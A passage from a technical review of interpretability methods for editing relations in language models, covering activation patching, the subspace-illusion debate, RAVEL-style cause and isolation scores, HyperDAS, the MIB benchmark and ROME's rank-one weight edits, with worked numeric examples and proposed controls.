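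Zhou's scoring catches some unintended changes, because it counts garbled answers and wrong facts as failures. One control replaced a question's state with the state from a question about the same position in another list. This should have left the answer unchanged, but Qwen gave one particular wrong fact in 1.7% of cases, Gemma in 13.9% and Llama in 6.1%. Replacing states in later layers often mixed the two lists. In one example, Gemma combined "baked trout" with "apple crumble" from the receiving list and answered "baked apple crumble".

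The edits are also not specific to one relation. When a vector estimated only on what people eat was rescaled to a suitable length, its success rate on every other relation was within five percentage points of that relation's own vector. Applying the vector to a single question affects only that answer, but leaving it on would probably also redirect answers about pets, cities and jobs.

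## Edits that work through directions the model does not use

Zhou's edits changed the answer through a code for the order of facts, which a researcher could have mistaken for a code for people. An edit can also go wrong in a more basic way, by acting along a direction that the model does not normally use in its computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens in a small example and two language tasks. Such an edit produces the right answer and works better than edits along random directions, but the model does not store the information in the subspace the researchers found.

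### How a patch can create its own effect

Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives the base input's state the source input's value along v and leaves the rest alone:

patched = base + (v·source − v·base) v

Suppose a state has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 differs between inputs, but later parts of the model use only coordinate 2, which is 0 for every input. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0).

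Let v be (1, 1)/√2. The values along v are 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the base, so the patch adds √2 times v, which is (1, 1). The patched state is (0, 1), so coordinate 2 has moved from 0 to 1 and the output changes. Copying both coordinates from the source instead gives (1, 0), which leaves coordinate 2 at 0 and the output unchanged.

A patch changes the output only if the two inputs differ along the patched direction and movement along that direction affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call coordinate 1 causally disconnected, because it differs between the inputs but does not affect the output, and coordinate 2 dormant, because it can affect the output but does not differ between the inputs. Patching either coordinate alone does nothing, and patching along an equal mixture of the two has the largest effect.

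Patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, has the opposite effect and gives (0, −1). In normal runs, the components along the two directions always change together and their effects cancel. The patch changes only one component, which exposes its effect.

Researchers can show that a direction is dormant only for the inputs they tried. Coordinate 2 might stay at 0 in prompts about instruments but encode a birthplace in other prompts. An edit to the instrument would then act through a direction that the model uses for another relation, and a test limited to prompts about instruments would not reveal this.

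### Name order in GPT-2 Small

The MLP in each layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, it computes 3,072 numbers for each token, and an output matrix converts them into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the hidden state. The matrix therefore maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, to zero.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction there with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn the subspace that, when patched, best produces a chosen change in the output. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. A few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to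 copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

The researchers trained one direction in that MLP and another in the hidden state after layer 8, then tested them on new names and a new sentence template. Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so it should have made the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much the log odds of the right name over the wrong one fell, as a percentage of the original value. A fall of 100% means the two names are equally likely on average.

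| What the patch copied | Fall in log odds | Wrong name became the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results match the two-coordinate example. Copying the full activation slightly raises the log odds of the right name, while copying one direction nearly halves them. Removing the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminates most of this drop, even though copying that part alone has no effect.

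The direction in the hidden state passes the same test. "Null space" has a looser meaning there because later components together read every direction of the hidden state, so Makelov and colleagues considered only the 192 dimensions read by three heads that copy names. They also found that only the heads from the earlier analysis wrote different values along the learned direction for the two name orders.

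Two further experiments make a hidden role for the MLP less likely. When the researchers replaced its weights with random matrices, they still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than the original. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, but it still passes on differences already present in its input. In the second experiment, patching 100 dimensions instead of one reduced the log odds by 62%, but the reduction shrank to 17% once the patch treated the null-space parts separately from the rest.

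Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that pass a signal. They recommend searching in the hidden state instead, because everything computed at a token has to pass through it, while a signal can bypass an MLP.

### Facts and rank-one edits

For the second task, the researchers took 40 pairs of facts from eight relations that GPT2-XL recalled correctly and trained a separate direction for each pair. For example, patching the MLP along one of these directions at the end of "Eiffel Tower" should make the model name Rome, the city of the Colosseum. The learned directions often had the intended effect. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the choice between the two answers, and so did patching along the learned direction with its null-space part removed.

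A one-dimensional patch is closely related to a permanent edit of the weights. Let W be the MLP's output matrix, x its activation for the fact to be changed and x′ its activation for the other fact. The patch changes the MLP's output by

(v·x′ − v·x) Wv

A rank-one edit replaces W with W + abᵀ, which changes the output for an input x by (b·x)a. If a is the change produced by the patch and b·x equals 1, the edit and the patch have the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. The edit also acts on every other token, but in the experiments this made almost no difference to whether the new answer appeared.

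The correspondence also roughly holds in reverse. ROME, a method for editing facts, makes a rank-one change to an MLP's weights. For layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with changes along one direction of the activation. These changes also depended on their component in the null space. Without it, they achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability.

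This could explain why ROME also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. An edit is allowed to change the model, so using a dormant direction is acceptable, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact beforehand.

### Whether these are illusions

Several of the researchers who developed DAS dispute this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) see the MLP directions as reflecting how distributed representations work. They argue that hidden states naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a good direction may have a large component in that matrix's null space.

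They support this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the real carrier of x and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along either direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Yet the third coordinate fails the null-space test when Wu and colleagues apply it. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching then raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase.

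The failure occurs only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that it spans, so its length should be 1. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, which restores the full effect. But the supposedly illusory direction leaves a vector on the same line, so it passes too. The test can't separate the two directions in this network because the output is a single number that depends on only one line of the state. An MLP that writes 768 numbers gives the test more information. The example therefore doesn't refute the test on GPT-2, but it does show that having a null-space part isn't enough to make a direction illusory.

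Wu and colleagues also think the experiments found too little to call an illusion. The MLP direction made the wrong name the top answer in only 4% of cases, compared with about 70% for the hidden state in their own replication. They consider 4% a failure to find any structure. The percentage fall in log odds can also exaggerate an effect. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half, but the model's behaviour is practically the same.

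That warning matters less here because the right name was initially about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. A fall of 46.7% would leave it roughly six times as probable, a substantial change even though the top answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component rarely has to change the answer by itself.

The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Training on one pair of facts can produce a direction that just returns the other fact's answer, and there are probably many such directions. Wu and colleagues would train a direction on many examples and test it on different ones. The 40 directions show that an edit can change a fact without locating it, but they aren't a fair test of a DAS direction trained to represent a relation across subjects.

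Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a feature. The MLP direction is a weak feature if the only requirement is that swapping activations along it makes the model behave as if a variable had changed, but it isn't one if the model must also write and read the variable there in normal runs. Both sides accept that rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the "illusory" direction look like the normal carrier of x. Makelov and colleagues reply that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the hidden state that bypasses it. They consider the boundary between these components meaningful because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

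The choice of definition matters more to someone who wants to change one relation and no other than to someone who only wants to change an answer. The stricter definition is the useful one for changing a single relation, because engineers have some basis for predicting what else depends on a direction if the model normally uses it for that relation, but almost no basis if the direction is dormant.

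### Parts with larger effects than the whole

In the table above, even the good direction in the hidden state had a larger effect than the whole hidden state (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies this pattern and proves that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction, as in the two-coordinate example, where the parts contribute +1 and −1 and the whole contributes 0.

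The usual training objective for DAS rewards directions the model does not use, because it keeps favouring any that make the new answer more probable. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect at the last state before the output. In Llama-3.2 3B, the usual objective produced a larger effect than changing the whole input on all 100 test pairs for one relation, the language spoken in a city.

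Ordinary DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at most places inside the network, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. These were hidden states, so editing the hidden state instead of an MLP does not solve the problem. A larger effect is not evidence of a cleaner representation. It also does not prove that a direction is useless, and whole-state patching can miss a variable whose effects cancel.

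*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effect, and patches the hidden state. In the two-coordinate example, the values along (1, 1) and (1, −1) always match, so separating them would increase the shared information that the method minimizes.

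### When an alignment map is too flexible

DAS usually applies a linear map, rotating the hidden state and replacing some of the new coordinates. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, also allows nonlinear maps between a network's states and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if these maps are unrestricted, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

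One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states at every layer. Another is that, for every possible output, some hidden state leads the later layers to produce it. The definition also requires the algorithm and the network to give the same outputs on the inputs studied. The map must be reversible, but it can be arbitrarily complicated.

The passage about Nora, who was born in Lima and lives in Oslo, shows roughly why this is enough. Each question has its own hidden state, so a flexible map can label the state for her birthplace "Nora, born in" even if the network has no separate record of the relation. When the algorithm changes "born in" to "lives in", the map has to turn the new label back into a hidden state. It can produce one from which the network outputs "Oslo", so the intervention succeeds because of the map.

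In the experiments, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John even in randomly initialised language models, which had learned nothing. They also fitted the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map needed may be more informative about the model than the final accuracy.

The theorem does not cover linear maps, and nearly all the edits to relations discussed so far are linear. The success of these edits is evidence only because linearity restricts what a map can do. But Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps sometimes scored above the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the maps may learn part of the task. Makelov and colleagues' result with a random MLP is another reason for caution, although that MLP was inside a trained model that already contained the signal.

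### What the tests reveal about dimension

Anyone who claims that a relation occupies a small subspace needs a way to count that subspace's dimensions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three tests on a different property, whether an answer is correct. They studied eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

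Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. In Qwen2 7B, steering from one end of the learned direction to the other lowered the error rate from 0.61 to 0.52. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, and steering along a perpendicular direction changed it by 0.3. The learned direction therefore affects the answers, but these results do not show how many dimensions the mechanism involves.

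Erasure means removing a direction and checking whether a linear classifier can still detect the property. In all five models tested, detection fell to chance. This doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses for the property either, because removing one direction is enough to hide any binary property from linear classifiers. Suppose correct answers have the state (1, 1, 1) and incorrect ones (−1, −1, −1), and three components each read a different coordinate. Removing the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 turns both states into (0, 0, 0), so none of the three components can tell them apart.

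Cho and colleagues argue that only DAS bounds the number of dimensions. They trained it with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions, swapping the part of the state inside the subspace between correct and incorrect answers. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Model | Best number of dimensions | AUC at the best number | AUC at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
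| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

From this they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect in these models, at the one layer tested in each.

The sweep does show that a small subspace is enough for the swap, which neither steering along one direction nor erasure was designed to measure. But the model's mechanism may use more dimensions than the swap requires. In the three-coordinate example, the two states differ only along (1, 1, 1), so a one-dimensional swap replaces all three coordinates. DAS would find one dimension, although the model reads three. Distinguishing the coordinates would require inputs on which they vary separately.

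The patching illusion weakens the bound further. DAS may find one direction that combines a difference the model does not use with an effect that is normally dormant, while the normal mechanism occupies several other dimensions. In that case, the size of the shortcut does not indicate the size of the mechanism. Working in the hidden state makes this less likely, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found excess effects there too. Comparing each point of the sweep with whole-state patching would help show how serious the problem is.

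The decline at 32 dimensions also does not show that the extra dimensions are irrelevant. A larger subspace can contain the best small one plus directions along which the inputs hardly differ, so in principle it should do about as well. The drops of 0.009 to 0.034 may occur because more parameters are harder to train on the same data.

For relations, the number of possible answers also matters. Erasing one direction may be enough to hide correctness, which has only two values, but it would not generally hide which of the six instruments in Hernandez and colleagues' data someone plays. If hiding the instrument took five dimensions, that could simply be because the data included six instruments.

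### Controls for a study of relations

A study that claims to have found the subspace of a relation should report the following, in addition to results for random directions:

- The effect of patching the whole state at the same token and layer, in the same units. If the subspace does better, the study should retrain it with an objective that aims for a fixed effect instead of the largest one.
- What happens without the parts of the subspace that later components ignore, with each remaining direction rescaled to length 1. In an MLP the output matrix defines these parts. In the hidden state, the researchers have to say which later components they mean.
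- Whether unedited states differ along the subspace when the relation's answer differs, and which components write those differences. The edits based on linear relational embeddings need this check too, because their larger steps may leave the normal range.
- How far the edited state lies from ordinary states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the problem, and the software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags states by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the normal variation in each direction. Its default threshold is 2. For raw distances in 4,096 dimensions that would be far too low, since typical states lie about 64 from the mean, so the threshold should come from unedited states.
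- Results for subjects, answers and wordings that played no part in training. One direction per pair of facts is not enough.
- Both the change in log odds and the share of top answers that changed, because either can mislead alone.
- The type of map and its number of trained parameters, with the same search repeated on a randomly initialised model. If the search succeeds there as well, its success in the trained model means little.
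- The full curve of results against the number of dimensions, over several training runs, and the number of different answers in the data. The curve should extend at least to one less than that number.
- The model's answers to other questions about the same subject, under the same edit and at the same strength. A subspace can pass every other check on this list and still carry more than one relation.

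## Changing one attribute of an entity and checking the others

For most of the edits described so far, researchers changed one answer and did not then ask the model other questions about the same subject. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that includes such questions. When an edit makes Llama 2 7B place Paris in Japan, the benchmark also checks the model's answers about the city's continent, language and time zone. The original scores are now mostly of historical interest, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and newer methods have scored higher on newer models. Researchers were still using the benchmark's questions and scoring in 2026.

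### Copying one attribute from another entity

The benchmark covers five types of entity, and every entity has all the attributes of its type:

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
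| Physical object | 563 | category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

For Llama 2, Huang and colleagues kept 400 to 800 entities of each type and the prompts that the model answered best, so its accuracy before any edit was at least 94%.

Each test patches activations between two prompts, which the paper calls an interchange intervention. The base prompt asks a question, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The source prompt mentions another city and need not ask anything, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The researchers run the model on both, take the hidden states at the last token of each city's name, and replace the state for Paris with

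h_Paris + P(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace. If the subspace carries the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". The researchers then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". They test each subspace in two ways, on entities that played no part in training and on familiar entities in new prompts.

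### Cause, isolation and their average

Three scores summarise the results for a subspace meant to carry attribute A:

cause = share of questions about A that now get the source entity's value

isolation = average, over the other attributes, of the share of questions that keep the original value

combined score = (cause + isolation) / 2

In a hypothetical edit meant to change an entity's country, the model gives the new country in 70 of 100 questions, so the cause score is 0.70. It keeps the original continent in 60 of 100 questions, the language in 45 of 50 and the time zone in 90 of 100. The isolation score is the average of these three rates, (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.80, and the combined score is 0.75. The isolation average gives each attribute equal weight however many questions it has, so pooling all 250 questions would give a different result, 0.78.

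An edit that does nothing gets a combined score of about 0.50, because its cause score is near 0 and its isolation score is near 1. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo completely also gets about 0.50, with a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0. A combined score is therefore informative only to the extent that it exceeds 0.50.

The isolation score can also be high when an edit fails completely on one attribute. Cities have five attributes besides country, so an edit to the country that always changes the language but never the other four still scores 0.80. The formula also doesn't require the two cities to differ on the attribute that should stay the same. If both are in Europe, the answer about the continent stays the same even if the edit swaps the continent too.

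### Scores below those of an edit that does nothing

Two of the methods, PCA and sparse autoencoders, find their directions without information about the attributes, and a classifier then picks the directions that best predict the attribute. The linear probe looks for the subspace whose removal does most to stop a linear classifier from recognising the attribute. A neuron mask selects individual coordinates of the hidden state by their effect on the answer, while DAS can select any directions. These are the scores in percent, with cause and isolation for new cities:

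| Method | Combined, new entities | Combined, new prompts | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

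Replacing the whole state scored about 40. Averaged over the five types, PCA and the sparse autoencoder separated attributes no better than an edit that does nothing. The autoencoder's isolation score for cities was high partly because its edits often had no effect. When the target was a city's language, it kept 91.8% of the other answers but changed the language in only 5.0% of cases.

Linear probes can identify an attribute accurately even when swapping the subspace they use rarely changes the model's answer. At layer 7, probes identified the continent of new cities with 96% accuracy. Swapping the probe's subspace at layer 16, where the researchers edited cities, changed the model's answer about the continent in only 21.0% of cases. The figures come from different layers, so they are not exactly comparable, but the gap is very large.

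Every method did poorly on birth years. Multi-task DAS changed a laureate's birth year in 2.0% of cases for new people and 12.3% for familiar people in new prompts. A swap copies whatever value the source has, so a general subspace for birth years should have worked for people outside the training data too.

### Adding isolation to the training objective

Ordinary DAS learns only from questions about the target attribute, where the answer should change. It has no reason to avoid directions that also affect other attributes. Huang and colleagues' multi-task version adds the questions whose answers should stay the same:

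loss = loss(target attribute) + average loss(other attributes)

This method finds a different subspace from ordinary DAS. For the country of new cities, it raised the isolation score from 30.1% to 82.7% but lowered the cause score from 83.8% to 65.6%.

The two scores trade off because a swap can only copy the difference between two cities, and can't be lengthened to compensate as the protected edit to Davis's instrument could. With the same numbers as in that example, suppose the country answer depends on the first coordinate of the hidden state, the language answer depends on 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and the two cities differ by (1, 0). The direction (0.8, −0.6) meets the null-space condition W_q d = 0 for language. The cities differ by only 0.8 along that direction, so the swap adds 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.64, −0.48). The language score doesn't change, but the country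 score moves by 0.64 instead of 1, which may be too little to change the answer.

For verbs, neither version of DAS reliably changed the past tense while keeping the other answers. With new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past tense in 92.0% of cases but kept only 11.9% of the other answers. The multi-task version kept 88.4% of the other answers but changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases. This supports the suspicion, raised by Xia and Kalita's results, that a past tense is hard to edit in isolation.

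### Pairs that stayed entangled

With ordinary DAS, almost every edit to a city also affected its continent and time zone. Swapping the continent subspace, for example, changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task training removed most of these effects, but it did not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. Language and continent could be separated.

Interchangeable property decoders had already suggested that properties such as country and language overlap, and this intervention confirms it for that pair. The result for latitude and longitude is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues describe them as less correlated than pairs such as country and time zone, so knowing one coordinate is little help in predicting the other. The model may store a location as a unit, or the swap may interfere with how it produces numbers, since both answers are numbers from a similar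 range. The scores don't distinguish these possibilities.

All five methods trained with labels had trouble with the same pairs, despite their different objectives. This makes it more likely that the overlap is a property of Llama 2 and not of one method, but all five used the same hidden states and data. The overlap also depends on depth. For the country subspace, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, which suggests that the model separates a city's attributes gradually.

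### When the continent ought to change

A city's country normally determines its continent. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, a consistent model should also place Paris in Asia, but the isolation score counts "Europe" as the right answer. For cities on different continents, an edit that always changes the continent to match and leaves the other four attributes alone gets an isolation score of 0.80 and a combined score of at most 0.90. An edit that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe can get 1.00 on both.

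Strict consistency would lower isolation even further. No place in Japan has the longitude or time zone of Paris, so at least three of the five protected attributes would have to change, and isolation could not exceed 0.40. Language need not change, because the country doesn't determine it, although the two usually go together. The country implies the continent, but not the reverse. Moving Paris to Asia rules out France but doesn't determine which Asian country should replace it, so there is no single correct answer to check.

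The benchmark is still useful, because it was designed to test whether a model represents attributes separately. If an edit changes the country but not the continent, the model evidently has some source for the continent other than the edited subspace. This is evidence about the model's structure, even though its answers contradict each other after the edit. Huang and colleagues contrast their benchmark with two others, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which test whether the logical consequences of an edit follow.

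A low isolation score for this pair is equally ambiguous. The country and the continent might happen to share directions, or later layers might compute the continent from the country. In the second case, a search for a subspace that changes only the country would fail, but the dependence would help someone correcting a fact, because the continent would update with the country.

One remedy is to decide separately for each pair of attributes what should happen. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, use a training target that could express such decisions:

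target = γ × (source's answer) + (1 − γ) × (original answer)

Both "answers" are the probabilities the model assigns to a list of options. The switch γ is 1 for questions about the edited attribute and 0 for the rest. Also setting γ to 1 for questions about the continent would train the edit to produce Japan and Asia together.

The scores are easiest to interpret for attributes with no logical connection, such as a laureate's field and birth year, because changing one should leave the other unchanged. For the field of new laureates, multi-task DAS scored 58.0% for cause and 86.9% for isolation. These scores are reasonable, but well short of an edit that reliably changes the field and leaves the other attributes alone.

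### HyperDAS on Llama 3

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, replaced the fixed subspace with one that a second network constructs. This network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's hidden states for both prompts. It then chooses which tokens to edit and which 128-dimensional subspace to swap. In Llama 3 8B, its average combined score was 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS:

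| Type | Cause, multi-task DAS | Isolation, multi-task DAS | Cause, HyperDAS | Isolation, HyperDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

Both scores improved for cities, but for laureates and occupations the method still changed the target only about half the time. The test prompts were new but most of the entities were not, so these figures are best compared with the "new prompts" results for Llama 2.

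The verb scores seem to contradict the earlier finding that past tenses can't be separated, but this test was easier. It covered only past tense and third-person singular, and nearly all 986 verbs appeared in both training and testing. The scores also depend on letting the method read from one token and write to another. When Sun and colleagues required it to treat both prompts alike, the scores fell to 42.3 for cause and 82.9 for isolation.

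A method this flexible can pass the test without finding a subspace. In an early version, the second network could see which attribute the base prompt asked about. It learned to edit only when that was the target attribute, which gives perfect isolation but no information about the model. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the prompt's question from the network. They also warn that such a method may add new information to the target model instead of finding what is already there.

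The subspace can vary from one pair of prompts to the next, so the scores are not strictly evidence for a single "country" subspace. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing for one by removing the connections through which the second network reads the target model's states. The subspace could then depend only on the description, although the choice of tokens could still vary. The cause score for cities hardly changed, at 68.2, but the isolation score fell from 93.9 to 83.9, so some of the isolation had come from adapting the subspace to the particular prompts.

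The subspaces for different attributes of a city were similar overall, and those for latitude and longitude were especially close. This is the same pair that was hard to separate in Llama 2, an older model studied with a different method.

### One accuracy for both requirements

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025) includes a smaller version of the city test, with country, continent and language as the attributes. It uses Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. Half of the questions are about the edited attribute and half are about another one. The benchmark reports one accuracy for all the questions, so an edit that does nothing again scores about 50%.

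The benchmark stayed open to new entries. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report two extensions of DAS from one team. One adds a small nonlinear network during training, and the other adds only a function, tanh, that squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. For Llama 3.1, the best layer gave the following accuracies:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
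|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Individual neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Country was the hardest attribute for nearly every method. A score of 64 is not much above 50, and we can't tell from this single accuracy what went wrong. Cause and isolation might both be 64%, or the edit might preserve every other attribute but change the country in only 28% of cases.

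In *MIB*, sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than the model's individual neurons. This is stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than the weak results in Huang and colleagues' tests, because *MIB* used large published autoencoders instead of training its own.

The extensions of DAS clearly improve on it, but Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gain because flexible nonlinear methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues proved this for unrestricted maps, and nobody has yet run the controls that would rule it out here. The version with the extra network did no better on cities than the simpler tanh version, so most of the gain doesn't require much flexibility.

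Results from 2026 have not changed this picture much. Muratore and Mathis train their subspaces on the model's own answers, without labels or prepared pairs of prompts. On the city test, their method trails DAS for all three attributes in both models but beats the other published methods in five of these six comparisons. Training without labels therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, though less than one might expect.

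*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses multi-task DAS to separate a city's language from its other five attributes, and samples questions about language five times as often as questions about the others. Sampling weights like these determine how the search balances isolation against the strength of the effect, so two subspaces for the same attribute may differ only because the researchers chose different weights. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies the cause and isolation scores to formal relations between classes. Because several wordings of an answer can be correct in this setting, it accepts any answer from a prepared set.

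### How many dimensions the subspaces needed

Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096 in Llama 2. Larger subspaces generally gave a higher cause score and lower isolation. They stress that multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the dimensions, but in their appendix, 512 or 2,048 gave the best combined score for most attributes. *MIB* followed those experiments and set its DAS subspaces to an eighth of the hidden state, or 512 dimensions in Llama 3.1. HyperDAS used 128, or about 3%.

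If each of the six city attributes had its own 512 dimensions, they would take up 3,072 in total and fit comfortably. At 2,048 dimensions each, only two could be separate, so the larger subspaces must overlap in most cases. When an edit stays isolated despite this overlap, it is because the shared directions have little effect on the other answers.

These numbers don't show how few dimensions an attribute needs, because even the smallest subspace in Huang and colleagues' search had more than 30 dimensions. Five would be enough for a linear choice among six continents, as with the six instruments.

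### What the scores leave out

An isolation score covers only the attributes tested. If the test omits Paris's mayor, river and best-known museum, an edit to its country could change the model's answers about them without lowering the score. This problem is worse for subspaces trained with the multi-task objective, because training protects the same attributes that the test checks. A fairer test would leave some attributes out of training and measure isolation on those.

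The scores also cover only the edited entity. They would not detect a change in the model's answers about Lyon, or about Tokyo when both cities appear in one prompt. Because they compare only the answer with the expected value, they don't measure the fluency of the text that follows. They don't measure general ability either. Like other tests that count only the top answer, they don't detect shifts in probability too small to change that answer.

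The scores also cover only facts that the model already gets right, because the researchers kept only cases it answered correctly before the edit. In *MIB*'s city task, Llama 3.1 was right only 66.5% of the time. An engineer would mostly want to edit the facts that a model gets wrong.

Good cause and isolation scores don't rule out the patching illusion. A normally dormant direction would score well on both if patching it changed only the model's answers about countries.

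## Editing a relation in the weights

The attribute swaps in Huang and colleagues' benchmark last for a single run of the model. Correcting a fact permanently requires changing the weights, and an edit to Miles Davis's instrument can then also change the model's answer about Carol Jantsch, who plays the tuba. Most weight-editing methods change one fact at a time, so for a relation, the damage to look for is a change to other facts about the same subject or to the same relation for other subjects.

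### A key and a value

ROME, the rank-one method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits the output matrix W of one MLP. It treats W as a memory that looks up values by key. The key k is the MLP's internal activation at the last token of the subject, and the value is Wk, the vector that the MLP adds to the hidden state there. To make the model answer that Davis plays the guitar, the editor records the key k* at "Davis" and uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes "guitar" the likely answer. A rank-one change to W then makes k* produce v*:

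W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) bᵀ

b = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it records how heavily ordinary inputs use each direction. For any key k, the edit adds

(b·k)(v* − Wk*)

to the MLP's output. The number b·k sets how strongly the edit acts on that input, and the vector v* − Wk* is what it writes. At k* itself, b·k* is 1 and the output is exactly v*.

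Including C in the formula turns b away from the directions in which ordinary keys vary most. Suppose k* is (1, 1) and C is diag(4, 1), so that ordinary keys vary mostly along the first coordinate. Then b is (0.2, 0.8), and an ordinary key such as (2, 0) receives 0.4 of the edit. Without C, b would be (0.5, 0.5) and the same key would receive all of it. With C, however, an unusual key such as (0, 1) receives more of the edit, 0.8 instead of 0.5.

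The formula can't use the key to protect Davis's other facts, because the key comes from the activation at "Davis", which doesn't depend on the question that follows. The edit therefore adds the same vector, d = v* − Wk*, to the layer's output whether the question is about his instrument or his birthplace. His birthplace is preserved only if d meets the null-space condition W_q d = 0, and training v* to raise the probability of "guitar" doesn't enforce that condition.

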